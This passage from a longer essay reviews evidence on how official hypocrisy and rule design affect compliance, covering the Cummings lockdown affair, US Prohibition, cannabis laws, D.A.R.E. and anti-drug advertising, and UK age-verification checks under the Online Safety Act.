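Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2020) provide the most direct evidence on how people reacted. For *Public compliance and COVID-19*, they surveyed just over 1,000 people in ten British cities three times that spring. The third survey, on 2–4 June, came less than two weeks after the story appeared, and 96% of respondents had heard about it. Of these, 84% thought Cummings's actions were unjustified and 68% said they felt angry.

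Yet 90% said they kept two metres from friends and family outside their household often or very often, and 80% said they would probably isolate for two weeks if a contact tracer asked them to, even without symptoms. Although 84% agreed that people in power bend the rules when they need to, only 16% thought it was all right to do so themselves.

Jackson and colleagues found that people who thought they could bend the rules reported less distancing and less willingness to cooperate with contact tracing. These people also tended to believe that people in power bent the rules too. But people who were angry with Cummings were more likely to keep their distance and less likely to think that bending the rules was acceptable. They may have seen him as an "anti-role model", an example of how not to behave.

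*Social norms, social identities and the COVID‐19 pandemic* attributes this to whether people saw Cummings as one of their own. His journey could make breaking lockdown seem normal to people who identified with the government, while those who saw him as an outsider could take pride in behaving differently. On this account, a hypocrite does the most damage among supporters, who are the most likely to follow the government's advice.

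However, the extra compliance may have caused the anger, rather than the other way round. People who had missed a funeral to obey the rules had more reason to be angry than people who had been visiting friends. Rule-breaking may likewise have led to cynicism, because people who were already bending the rules may have found it convenient to believe that everyone in power did too. Both patterns come from the June survey alone, so they do not show who changed after 22 May.

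In April and mid-May, Jackson and colleagues had found that people followed the lockdown more because of social norms than because they feared the police. If fear of a penalty did little to keep people at home, the news that Cummings had escaped one should not have weakened compliance much by reducing that fear. By June, people who saw the law as legitimate were more likely to keep their distance, which had not been true in the earlier surveys. The researchers suggest that general respect for the law may matter more once the rules become less clear.

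A breach can also reduce compliance by silencing the people who explain the rules. Chris Whitty and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief medical and scientific advisers, resisted pressure to join the daily press conference on 25 May. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Vallance wrote that announcing new measures there would "undermine our credibility". The interruption was longer in Northern Ireland, where deputy First Minister Michelle O'Neill attended a funeral in June 2020 that caused a dispute over the rules. First Minister Arlene Foster then refused to hold joint press conferences with her for about ten weeks. Even people who felt as bound by the rules as before got less clear advice.

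### Bending the rules

People seem to have reinterpreted the rules more often than they openly defied them. Williams, Armitage and colleagues held 12 online focus groups with 51 people between September and November 2020 for *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others* (2021). Participants complained that politicians interpreted the rules to suit themselves, and they asked why the public should do any better. One said that people who did not respect the government would follow the rules they chose and make up the rest, using Christmas or a wedding as the excuse.

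Some participants described outright refusal. One woman would not wear a mask, and another participant met a man who mocked social distancing and insisted on shaking hands. But most said they tried to follow the rules. They tended to describe their own lapses as mistakes caused by confusing instructions, and other people's as deliberate. This is a flattering way to see oneself, so it is hard to tell from interviews how much of the rule-bending was intentional.

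The Nuffield Foundation's *Using ‘common sense’ and gender inequalities behind COVID-19 rule breaking* summarises interviews in which many people explained their decisions by repeating Johnson's advice to use common sense. Cummings similarly defended himself by saying he had used his judgement in exceptional circumstances. Reinterpreting a rule in this way falls somewhere between ignoring it and routing around it, since the person reasons their way past the rule and can still feel law-abiding.

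The affair was only one source of this behaviour, and probably a minor one by the autumn. *Facilitators and barriers to compliance with COVID-19 guidelines* sorted written answers from 17,500 British adults into topics. Lack of trust in the government made up 6.55% of what they wrote about obstacles to compliance, and anger about Cummings was only part of that. Three topics about complicated, confusing or regionally varying rules together made up about 11%. Money was also an obstacle. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry cites advice from November 2020 that people in all groups were keen to self-isolate when asked, but the poorest were least able to.

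### The Downing Street parties

In November 2021, newspapers began to report that staff had held parties in Downing Street while restrictions banned most social gatherings. *Ethical leadership supports safety voice by increasing risk perception* mentions more than 50 police fines, including those given to Johnson and the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak. According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, Helen MacNamara, the former deputy cabinet secretary, told the Inquiry that it would be hard to name one day when people in the building had followed the rules properly.

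The Inquiry concluded that rule-breaking by politicians and advisers had undermined public confidence and significantly increased the risk that people would stop complying. According to the BBC, the Inquiry's evidence included a poll from the time in which almost half of respondents said they were unlikely to stick to Christmas restrictions because of what had gone on in Number 10.

That is a large number, but it measures what people said they would do when asked in the middle of a scandal. Threatening to disobey is also an easy way to express disgust. England ended up with no legal limit on Christmas gatherings in private homes that year, so most of those people never had to decide whether to obey one.

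*Mapping the sociodemographic distribution and self-reported justifications for non-compliance with COVID-19 guidelines* drew on surveys of tens of thousands of people at three points, the last in January 2022, when the Downing Street parties dominated the news. People who were sceptical of the government were more likely to break the guidelines, especially if they doubted the reasons given for them. Their views ranged from thinking ministers were incompetent or self-interested to believing full conspiracy theories. Many of these people would have distrusted the government anyway, so the finding does not show how many stopped complying because of the parties.

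The parties are a weaker test of how hypocrisy affects compliance than the Cummings affair, because people learned about them only after the rules the staff had broken were gone. People who had followed those rules could be angry about what they had given up, but they could no longer respond by disobeying. Cummings's journey became public while the lockdown was still partly in force, so people could respond by breaking the same rules.

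## Alcohol Prohibition, cannabis laws and school drug education

The strictest lockdown rules lasted a few months, but Prohibition in the United States lasted nearly fourteen years, from January 1920 to December 1933. Americans had time to see how seriously the authorities took the ban and to settle into new habits. The Eighteenth Amendment to the Constitution outlawed making, selling and transporting intoxicating liquor, but not drinking it.

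### Prohibition and how much Americans drank

Prohibition had large exemptions. Doctors could prescribe whiskey, clergy could obtain wine for services, and people could drink alcohol they had stored at home before the ban began. Enforcement was also limited. The federal government started with about 1,500 agents nationwide, Maryland never passed its own enforcement law, and New York repealed its law in 1923.

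Some Americans had rejected the ban before it started. WETA's *The Man in the Green Hat* (2020) reports that on a ship bringing soldiers home from France in 1919, all but 98 of 2,200 men voted against Prohibition in a straw poll. The army had been giving them cognac with their rations, so they were not a fair sample of the country. One passenger, George Cassiday, later spent ten years selling alcohol to members of Congress.

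Cassiday made up to 25 deliveries a day, according to The Mob Museum's *Odd Facts and Stories from Prohibition*. The Capitol Police let him in at all hours, and friends in Congress found him a room in the House Office Building. He was arrested in 1925 while carrying six quarts of whiskey to a member, pleaded guilty, and moved his business to the Senate Office Building. Outside the Beltway's *How Congress Got Booze During Prohibition* repeats his estimate that four in five members drank, though as a bootlegger he would have met more drinkers than abstainers.

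Prohibition was therefore largely unenforced, and it was also hypocritical. The members who drank were not breaking the law, which punished sellers, but they kept the ban in force while ignoring its purpose in their own offices.

Drinking seems to have fallen a long way at first under Prohibition. Nobody kept sales figures for an illegal trade, so economists have to estimate consumption indirectly. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel (1991) used four measures that tend to rise and fall with drinking: deaths from cirrhosis, deaths from alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. They worked out how each measure had moved with consumption in years with reliable figures, then used that relationship to estimate consumption in the years without them.

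By one estimate, drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then recovered to 60–70% over the next several years. It hardly changed when Prohibition ended, and took roughly another decade to return to its old level. If the ban alone had been holding drinking down by a third in 1933, drinking should have jumped when the ban ended. Perhaps it stayed low because people could not afford more in the Depression, or had got used to drinking less.

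These proxies can mislead. Arrests for drunkenness fall when people drink less, but also when police enforce the law less or take bribes. Deaths from cirrhosis can fall soon after people cut down, because the liver partly recovers, but heavier drinking takes years or decades to kill. Cirrhosis figures would therefore show an early drop in drinking fairly quickly but miss some of the later rise.

Miron's later work suggests a smaller effect. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the ban had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. The effect is hard to measure partly because deaths from cirrhosis were already falling before 1920. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) suggests that earlier federal measures against alcohol may have contributed to that decline, so comparing the 1920s with the 1910s overstates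 Prohibition's effect. Dills and Miron estimated that Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10–20%, while bans by individual states had little effect. On balance, the national ban probably reduced drinking, mostly in its first years, but by how much is uncertain.

A law that so many people flouted could still have reduced drinking by making alcohol expensive. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* cites figures showing that the price of beer rose by more than 700% and spirits by 270%. In the illustrative model, the ban increased c, the effort and cost of getting round the rule, even for people who felt no obligation to obey and did not fear punishment.

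In those figures, beer also became more than twice as expensive relative to spirits, because bulky barrels are harder to hide than bottles of whiskey. Americans adapted by drinking more spirits than they had before the ban, according to the Cato Institute. A drinker who switched from beer to whiskey might have drunk less often but faced a greater risk from each glass.

Miron is less sure that prices rose much overall, since bootleggers avoided taxes and regulations. Miron suggests a "forbidden fruit" effect, another name for reactance, as one of several possible reasons why drinking fell only slightly.

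Cassiday's dealings do not explain why drinking recovered, because most of the recovery had already happened when he told his story to the press shortly before the midterm elections of November 1930. People knew earlier that some officials drank, so hypocrisy may have played a part, but the timing fits better with bootleggers building up their supply.

The story may have had more effect on votes. The Hill's *The Man in the Green Hat* links it to the Republicans' losses in 1930, though the Depression was then a year old and would have hurt the governing party anyway. Voters who despised the law could support politicians who would repeal it, an option that participants in a laboratory don't have.

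### What people know about cannabis law

American cannabis laws offer a good test of whether people know the penalties meant to deter them, because the penalties have differed so much between states. About a dozen states "decriminalised" possession in the 1970s, which usually meant that someone caught with a small amount faced a civil fine instead of possible jail, though selling cannabis remained illegal. MacCoun, Pacula and colleagues (2008), in *Do Citizens Accurately Perceive Marijuana Sanction Risks?*, found that in 2001 five of the twelve states known for decriminalisation still treated possession as a crime, while seven states without that label had stopped doing so.

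At first, people noticed when their state changed its cannabis laws. In states that did so between spring 1976 and summer 1977, the share of final-year high school students who thought possession could lead to jail fell from 58% in 1976 to 18% in 1980. In states that kept their old laws, it fell only from 39% to 35%.

A generation later, the difference had almost disappeared. MacCoun and colleagues used national surveys of adults from 2001 to 2003. In the 2001 survey, 31% of people in decriminalised states thought jail was the maximum penalty for a first offence of possessing an ounce or less, compared with 33% elsewhere. Nearly a third in each group said they did not know, and 6% overall thought a jail sentence was mandatory, although no state required one.

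People who had used cannabis in the past year knew somewhat more about the penalties than adults in general. Living in a decriminalised state multiplied their odds of naming a fine or probation, instead of jail, by about 1.7, compared with 1.3 for adults in general. But the number of arrests in a state was unrelated to what people thought the maximum penalty was.

MacCoun and colleagues suggest that people learned about the law from the publicity when it changed, then gradually forgot. This resembles the drink-driving crackdown that Tyler describes, in which most of the effect came from the announcement. It also means that a government can soften a penalty, or leave a harsh one unenforced, without most people finding out.

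The evidence on behaviour does not fit deterrence neatly. Early studies mostly found that decriminalisation had no effect on cannabis use, even though students at the time could tell the difference between the laws. Several later studies found that it increased use, even though adults by then could barely tell the difference. MacCoun and colleagues conclude that either some of these studies must be wrong or researchers do not adequately understand the psychology of deterrence.

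### Why people do not use cannabis

Even people who knew the law faced little risk of arrest. MacCoun and colleagues cite an estimate that an American cannabis user had about a 3% chance of being arrested in a year. A weekly user facing that average risk would be arrested about once in every 1,700 occasions of use. The annual risk is far below the 30% threshold that Tyler reports. Surveys accordingly find that people who think punishment is likely are only modestly less inclined to use cannabis, and that the severity of the penalty has a weak and unreliable effect.

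Scarcity does not explain why students abstained from cannabis. In the annual Monitoring the Future survey, the share of final-year American high school students who had used cannabis in the past month fell from about 37% in 1979 to 12% in 1992. Throughout the 1980s, more than 80% of final-year students said they could get it easily.

*The Mental Health Risks of Adolescent Cannabis Use* notes that young people began to see cannabis as riskier before the long decline in use. In *Explaining recent increases in students' marijuana use*, Bachman, Johnston and O'Malley (1998) found that changes in perceived risk and disapproval could account for both that decline and the rise that followed in the 1990s.

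Behaviour can also change opinions, since a student who tries cannabis and enjoys it may stop disapproving. The order of events in the 1980s makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Many people seem to avoid cannabis because they think it would harm them or because they and their friends disapprove of it.

### Use after legalisation

CED Clinic's *What Happens After Cannabis Laws Change?* summarises a systematic review, published in July 2026, of 176 reports that compared places or periods with different cannabis policies. Looser laws often increased adult use, which suggests that the stricter laws had made some difference. The effects on young people varied with the policy and the population.

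Canada legalised cannabis in October 2018. The share of people aged 15 and over who had used it in the past year rose from about 15% in 2017 to 21% in 2019, according to *A quantitative projection of the net health effects of cannabis legalization*. A slightly different measure, non-medical use among people aged 16 and over, had reached 26% by 2024. *Cannabis Use and Misuse Following Recreational Cannabis Legalization* (McDonald, Doggett and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,428 Canadian adults for five years after legalisation and found that they used cannabis slightly more often but misused it slightly less.

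These increases suggest that the ban had deterred some people, despite the low risk of arrest. But besides removing the penalty, legalisation can bring shops, branded products and a reliable supply, and it makes people more willing to admit cannabis use in surveys.

In the Netherlands, some of these changes happened at different times. MacCoun and colleagues describe research that found Dutch decriminalisation in the 1970s had no measurable effect on cannabis use for about a decade. Use grew later, and the researchers tentatively attributed this to the rapid spread of coffee shops selling cannabis. Use can also rise under a ban. *Cannabis use among adolescents and young adults in Germany* reports that significantly more young adults used cannabis in 2023 than in 2008, although it was illegal throughout.

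MacCoun and colleagues describe a study of American hospital emergency rooms in the late 1970s. Cities in decriminalised states recorded more cases involving marijuana and fewer involving other drugs. This might mean that some users had switched from harder drugs to marijuana, which carried a milder penalty. Counting only cannabis users would miss any such benefit.

Cannabis usually remains illegal for teenagers after adults can legally buy it. In *Legalizing Youth-Friendly Cannabis Edibles and Extracts and Adolescent Cannabis Use*, Mital and Nguyen (2025) studied 106,032 Canadian adolescents and linked legalisation to a 26% rise in the share using cannabis (for example, from 20 in every 100 to about 25). The adolescents also came to see cannabis as less harmful. Teenage use in California also rose with legalisation, then fell during the pandemic, according to Psychiatric News' *Teen Cannabis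 Use in California Rose With Legalization, Fell With COVID-19*.

Germany has so far had a different experience. Since April 2024 it has allowed adults to possess and grow limited amounts of cannabis, but not to buy it in ordinary shops. A year later, 4.6% of girls and 7.2% of boys aged 12 to 17 had used cannabis in the previous twelve months, according to *One year after partial legalisation in Germany*. Both figures were slightly lower than in 2023, but the differences could be due to chance.

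One year is a short time, but the contrast suggests that shops and attractive products matter more to teenagers than the legal status of adult use. Evidence from Quebec also suggests this. The province set a legal age of 21 and restricted edible and vaping products, and consumption there has reportedly been more stable than elsewhere in Canada.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics often call cannabis laws hypocritical because governments that ban cannabis to protect health also allow the sale of alcohol, which does a great deal of harm. Police also enforce the laws unequally. The American Civil Liberties Union's *A Tale of Two Countries* (2020) found that Black Americans were 3.6 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for marijuana possession in 2018, although the two groups used it at similar rates.

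Either complaint could make people feel less obliged to obey, but it is harder to show that either leads anyone to use cannabis. The figures on use above do not separate people who think the law is hypocritical from those who think it is fair. Even a survey that did so might mislead, because people who already use cannabis have a good reason to find the comparison with alcohol persuasive. The Cummings research has the same problem.

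Legalisation is also a poor test, because it leaves adults with no rule to obey or defy. It removes the double standard for them, and their use has often gone up, but that increase doesn't show how they respond to a rule they think is unfair. A better study would ask teenagers who have never used cannabis how fair they think the law is, then see which of them start. It would need to compare teenagers with similar friends and similar views about the drug's risks, since those could affect both their opinion of the law and whether they start.

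In interviews, people are more likely to say that the law makes official information less credible. A 29-year-old man interviewed for *Attitudes to Cannabis Use and Public Prevention Information Among Young Adults*, a Swedish study, said that authorities struggle to seem credible under a zero-tolerance policy. He blamed the legislation more than the way officials communicated. On this view, people doubt official warnings because they expect officials to defend the ban whatever the evidence.

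### Lessons that made no difference

Drug education tries to get children to follow a rule by giving them reasons. The best-known American programme is D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education), which has sent police officers into classrooms since 1983. It can be performative much as a rule can, because a school that hosts an officer is visibly doing something about drugs whether or not the lessons work. *D.A.R.E./keepin’ it REAL elementary curriculum* (Hansen, Beamon and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 6,000 police agencies still deliver the programme to over 1.2 million American pupils.

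The original D.A.R.E. lessons did not work. *The effectiveness of Drug Abuse Resistance Education (project DARE)* (1996) compared 23 elementary schools randomly assigned to 16 weeks of D.A.R.E. with eight schools that taught their usual drug education. Five years later, the two groups did not differ in drug use. In *Project DARE* (1999), Lynam, Milich and colleagues surveyed 1,002 people at age 20, ten years after they had taken either D.A.R.E. or standard lessons. They found few differences in drug use, attitudes or self-esteem, and none favored D.A.R.E.

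The comparison groups also had lessons about drugs, so these results mean that D.A.R.E. was no better than ordinary drug education. They do not show how children would have fared with no drug education.

Researchers who combined the evaluations found much the same. *How effective is drug abuse resistance education?* (1994) reviewed eight rigorous studies, which found effects on drug use of 0.00 to 0.11 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009) covered 20 studies and also found an overall effect below 0.2.

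In *Project D.A.R.E. outcome effectiveness revisited*, West and O'Neal (2004) estimated a small effect of 0.023 standard deviations in D.A.R.E.'s favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.08. If 20% of pupils would otherwise have used a drug, the central estimate implies that roughly 19.4% did so after D.A.R.E. The interval runs from about 17.8%, a slight benefit, to 21.1%, a slight harm.

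So D.A.R.E. had close to no effect on average. West and O'Neal's interval is consistent with at most a small backfire effect, in which children who took part ended up worse off than those who did not. Some groups may still have reacted badly. *Assessing the Effects of School-Based Drug Education*, a six-year study, reported that drug use rose slightly among suburban pupils who took D.A.R.E., while urban and rural pupils benefited a little. Researchers who look at several subgroups will sometimes find such patterns by chance, so this result needs support from other studies before anyone relies on it.

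D.A.R.E. has since replaced its lectures with a more interactive curriculum. Hansen and colleagues reported that the new curriculum delayed drinking and vaping among children of about 11, but their study is weak. It compared each pupil with an imaginary counterpart, which a computer generated from earlier surveys of other young people, rather than with a real comparison group. Only 24% of the pupils completed usable follow-up surveys, and the pandemic probably gave children fewer chances to drink. D.A.R.E. America commissioned the evaluation.

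### Advertisements that may have backfired

The evidence of harm is stronger for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign, on which the US government spent nearly $1 billion between 1998 and 2004. In *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*, Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008) interviewed a national sample of young people up to four times, starting with 8,117 and ending with 5,126. They asked how many of the advertisements the young people remembered, then tested whether exposure predicted attitudes and marijuana use in the next round, about a year or more later.

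The campaign reached its audience. In *The Best Laid Plans*, Hornik and Jacobsohn (2009) report that 94% of respondents recalled at least one anti-drug message a month, and that a typical respondent recalled two or three a week. But marijuana use was no lower in 2004 than in 2000, and people who had seen more advertisements were no more opposed to it.

Most analyses found no effect, but several of the delayed effects were the opposite of those intended. Of the young people who had seen fewer than four advertisements a month, 82.3% said in the next round that they definitely intended to avoid marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who had seen twelve or more. Young people with greater exposure in the third round were also slightly more likely to start using marijuana by the fourth. The strength of this association was 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.22,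 so it was only just distinguishable from chance.

The advertisements were not assigned at random, so young people who watched more television would have seen more of them, and might have been more likely to try marijuana anyway. Hornik and colleagues adjusted for many such differences and for earlier attitudes, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A federal audit, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*, found that exposure was associated with more young people starting marijuana in one round, and over the whole campaign among girls and among children aged about 12 to 13. Exposure made no difference to how many existing users quit.

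The campaign also does not show that exaggeration was to blame. Many of the advertisements taught young people how to refuse drugs or promoted alternatives such as sport, and the campaign concentrated on the harms of marijuana only from late 2002. Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that seeing so many advertisements may have led young people to think drug use was common among their peers. If so, even an accurate advertisement could backfire, as a prohibition sign may when people can see that others have ignored it.

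A later version of the campaign linked not using marijuana to independence and ambition. Drug War Facts' *Evaluation of Revamped Media Campaign* quotes a study by Slater and colleagues, which found that young people who had seen more of this version were less likely to start using marijuana. The study relied on the same kind of evidence as the finding that the first campaign did harm, so anyone who accepts that finding should probably accept this one too.

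### Whether exaggeration discredits other warnings

People often say that if adults exaggerate the dangers of cannabis, children will stop believing them about heroin. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Suppose a pupil is 80% sure that a teacher is reliable about drugs, then discovers that the teacher said something false about cannabis. If a reliable teacher would make such a mistake one time in ten and an unreliable one would make it half the time, the pupil's confidence should fall to 44%:

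(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44

These numbers are invented, and how far the damage spreads depends on whom the pupil blames. A pupil who thinks the teacher is careless will also doubt the warning about heroin, but one who thinks adults are merely silly about cannabis may still believe everything else they say. The teacher's reputation hardly matters if the pupil has other reasons to fear heroin, such as an addicted relative.

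There is better evidence that people stop trusting warnings about the same drug. The Swedish interviewees said scare stories might work on children, but that older teenagers question them once they or their friends have tried cannabis. Drug workers interviewed for *Practitioners’ perspectives on unintended effects of illicit drug use prevention* said Australian audiences dismiss advertisements showing extreme cases, such as a methamphetamine user smashing hospital windows, because most users they know do not behave like that. Some cited a campaign portraying cannabis users as giant sloths, which teenagers turned into a joke.

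A warning may work better if people believe or like it, but this is hard to establish. *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms* includes a study of 2,993 American adolescents who watched advertisements from the national campaign. Among existing cannabis users, those who thought well of the advertisements used less a year later. They may have liked the advertisements because they were already thinking of stopping.

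Campaigners sometimes stretch this evidence. The Marijuana Policy Project (MPP, 2009) argued that "lying to kids does more harm than good" and cited a two-year survey of adolescents. When participants' expectations of marijuana changed, their intentions to use it tended to change too, especially among those who had started using it. This suggests that experience can outweigh second-hand warnings. But the survey did not compare honest warnings with exaggerated ones, and MPP reports no evidence from it that participants came to distrust warnings about other drugs.

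Nadler's experiments on unjust laws make it plausible that exaggerated lessons about cannabis could lead pupils to distrust warnings about other drugs. A direct test would give some pupils accurate lessons about cannabis and others exaggerated ones, let both groups learn the truth, and then measure how much they believed a warning about a different drug. It would also have to track their drug use, because pupils who distrust a teacher may still avoid heroin.

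British students interviewed for *Factors Influencing Co‐Use of Tobacco and Cannabis Amongst Young Adults* seem to have judged the two drugs separately. They accepted what they had learned about tobacco at school, but those who had seen no obvious harm from cannabis tended to dismiss warnings about it. One student said he would have welcomed lessons on cannabis but had never had any, and he relied on dealers he trusted instead.

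## Age checks on websites in the United Kingdom

Like Prohibition, the Online Safety Act 2023 restricts suppliers, in this case websites and apps, rather than their customers. Neither children nor adults face a penalty under it for bypassing an age check. The threat of a fine can therefore influence companies, but whether users comply depends on other things, such as how hard the check is to bypass, whether they think they ought to respect it, and what they have to hand over.

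### The law and the methods

Sites that publish their own pornography have had to check visitors' ages since January 2025, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Similar duties began on 25 July 2025 for services where users share content with each other. If children are likely to use such a service and it allows pornography or harmful material about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, it must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep that material from under-18s.

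The Act does not require a service to set a minimum age, or to use a highly effective check to enforce one. A social network with its own limit of 13 can keep asking for a birth date, at least until the government's planned ban on some social media for under-16s takes effect. The government expects that ban, which follows Australia's, to start in spring 2027. Many of the weak checks that children meet therefore enforce a company's own rules rather than the Act's.

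Tick boxes and requests for a birth date rely on users to tell the truth. In facial age estimation, software guesses a person's age from a selfie or a short video. Because the guess can be a few years out, Ofcom recommends setting a "challenge age" above 18 and requiring a second check for anyone who seems younger than that age, much as shops ask for proof from anyone who looks under 25. For a document check, the user uploads a passport or driving licence and software compares its photograph with the user's face. A credit card check works because British lenders issue credit cards only to adults. Ofcom accepts these last three methods, and four others, as capable of being highly effective if a service sets them up properly.

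BMG Research asked 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 which checks they had met, and whether those checks would stop people their age.

| Check | Had met it | Of those, thought it effective | Of those, thought it ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick box | 57% | 42% | 54% |
| Birth date | 56% | 50% | 46% |
| Face estimation | 26% | 73% | 23% |
| Payment card | 17% | 74% | 21% |
| Identity app | 14% | 79% | 15% |
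| Identity document | 17% | 86% | 12% |

The children have the least faith in the two checks they encounter most often, and Ofcom, the regulator, does not accept either of them.

Ofcom enforces the Act. It has investigated the providers of 88 adult sites, most of which then added checks or blocked British visitors, and has fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million. The 32 services that Ofcom examined completed over 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Whether the Act is effective depends on what users do when they meet a check.

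### Estimates of VPN use

Much of the public argument has been about VPNs (virtual private networks), which can make a user appear to be in another country. ISPreview's *Ofcom Monitoring UK VPN Use Due to Circumvention of Online Safety Act* (2025) quotes an October 2025 letter to the government from Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, who wrote that daily use of VPN apps had temporarily doubled to 1.5 million users and fallen to about 1 million by the end of September. The Independent reports Ofcom's figures over a longer period, with about 650,000 daily users before 25 July, more than 1.4 million in mid-August and around 900,000 in November.

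Ofcom's figures for VPN use are estimates, not counts of users. Ofcom told ISPreview that its supplier combines several sources of data to train models that estimate usage. *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom's reply to a request for information, names the supplier as Apptopia, a company that sells data on apps.

In July 2026, Ofcom replaced these estimates with figures from another company, Similarweb, which show 1.2 million daily users before 25 July 2025 and 2.2 million afterwards, with the increase lasting. Both sets of figures show use roughly doubling, but only the earlier set shows it then falling, to 900,000. Citing that fall as proof that people got used to the checks therefore means relying on estimates that Ofcom no longer uses.

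Neither set of figures shows users' ages or what they were doing. An adult using a VPN to avoid showing a passport to a pornography site looks the same in the data as a 14-year-old using one to get into the site, or a commuter using one to protect a bank password on public Wi-Fi.

Several of the more dramatic "surge" figures in the news came from companies that sell VPNs, which have an interest in seeming popular. A percentage increase also means little without the starting number. If a firm's daily sign-ups rose from 50 to 1,000, it could truthfully announce a surge of 1,900%.

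### Traffic to pornography sites

The Independent also reports Ofcom figures showing that the best-known pornography sites lost visitors in Britain between July and August 2025. Unique visitors fell by 31% at Pornhub, 28% at xHamster and 24% at XVideos. In a later report, Ofcom used Similarweb's estimates for about 21,000 adult sites and found that total daily visitors had fallen by roughly a third since the checks began.

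Some of the missing visitors were still using the sites but weren't counted, because Similarweb's figures leave out people who were already connected to a VPN when they started browsing. Others may have cut down. Ofcom cites a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, in which 47% of adults said they had watched less pornography since the checks came in.

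Others moved to sites without checks. Ofcom followed 17 such sites and found that ten gained visitors, including one that grew from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. But switching between the 21,000 sites would not reduce the total, so it can't explain the overall fall.

People can still easily switch to pornography sites that don't check their age. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain had age checks and another ten blocked British visitors, which left 26 open to anyone. No more than a quarter of sites with little traffic had checks. The number of checked sites in the top 100 has been falling since January 2026, because unchecked sites have grown popular enough to displace them.

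### Searches under American state laws

American states offer a better way to separate VPN use from moving to another site, because their age-verification laws took effect on different dates. Louisiana's was the first, in January 2023, and by January 2026 half the states had one, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google search data to compare states with and without these laws in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* They published the final version in 2026 as *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*.

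The study compares two large sites that responded differently to the laws. Pornhub obeyed them, either by checking ages or by blocking everyone in the state, while XVideos, which is based in the Czech Republic, ignored them. Lang and colleagues used a method called synthetic control to estimate how people in each state with a law would have searched without it, based on trends in other states that had moved in the same way beforehand. They registered their predictions in advance, but after looking at Louisiana's data, so only the other states test those predictions.

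In the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than they would otherwise have been. Searches for XVideos were 48% higher, searches for "VPN" 24% higher and searches for "porn" 4% higher. The pattern held across 3,200 versions of the analysis with different technical choices.

These percentages suggest that moving to an unchecked site was a more common response than getting a VPN, but they do not measure how many people did either. Google scales each term against its own peak, so a 48% rise in one is not directly comparable to a 24% rise in another. More than half of the extra VPN searches came in the first of the three months, compared with 38% of the extra searches for XVideos. This difference could arise even if people kept using their VPNs, because someone who has installed one has no need to search again, while someone who visits XVideos may search for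 it every time.

In all but one of the states that followed Louisiana, Pornhub blocked all visitors instead of checking their ages. Adults there could not comply, so the result mostly shows what people do when a site blocks them. Lang and colleagues also could not tell adults from children. Ofcom cites two later American studies that measured visits instead of searches and also found that people moved to sites without age checks.

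XVideos also shows that the effect of age checks depends heavily on whether rival sites follow the same rule. In the American states, where it ignored the law while Pornhub obeyed, people searched for it more. In Britain, where the ten most popular pornography sites all now have checks, it lost nearly a quarter of its visitors in a month.

### Children whose devices Ofcom tracked

Ofcom's most direct evidence about children comes from software that recorded which sites 701 children aged 8 to 14 visited over 28 days, between October 2025 and March 2026. Eight per cent opened at least one pornography site, and half of that group opened only sites with age checks. Nearly nine in ten of the visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children left when they met an age check.

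Some left to look for another site. Five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier round, before the checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, which would look like a success in Pornhub's own records, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy who had used only Pornhub in the earlier round visited 25 different sites in this one.

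Five children are too few to show how common this is, and 8% of the panel is only about 56 children. The study also left out older teenagers, who are most likely to have the skill and interest to get in.

Data on 15- to 17-year-olds' use of dating apps is less encouraging. In May 2025, 12% visited at least one of the three most popular apps, and the figure was still 12% in December, when the apps had age checks. The samples were small (193 and 118), but several dating services at the time were using face estimation without a challenge age, and two of the four that Ofcom examined did not test whether the camera was filming a live person. A method that Ofcom approves can be nearly as weak as a tick box if a company implements it carelessly.

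### What children say they have done

BMG Research carried out its survey in May 2026. In most cases a parent answered first and then passed the device to the child, so some children may have kept quiet about what they had done.

Besides the 39% who had got past a check, another 14% had tried and failed. Most successes involved simple checks. Of the children who succeeded, 63% had pretended to be someone old enough, most often by giving a false birth date, and 27% had used settings or tools that changed their apparent location. Most found it easy, whichever method they used.

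Far fewer children had got past a strong check by deception. Among those who had posed as someone older, 11% had used a relative's identity details, 5% someone else's, and 6% a disguise or an altered image. Allowing for overlap, these groups make up at most about 5% of all children. Similarly, Ofcom found that 5% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they had got round a highly effective check in the past year, though it warns that children may under-report this.

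More children avoided checks than defeated them. BMG Research found that 37% had deliberately left for a website, app or game with no check, and 34% had picked one because its check was easy to get round. In total, 53% had done at least one of these.

Of those who had picked a service without an age check, 52% wanted a game or gaming community, 38% a chat or messaging app, and only 21% adult content. BMG Research acknowledges that some may have been thinking of sites that don't need a check. A child who picks one harmless game over another because it starts faster is not bypassing any protection.

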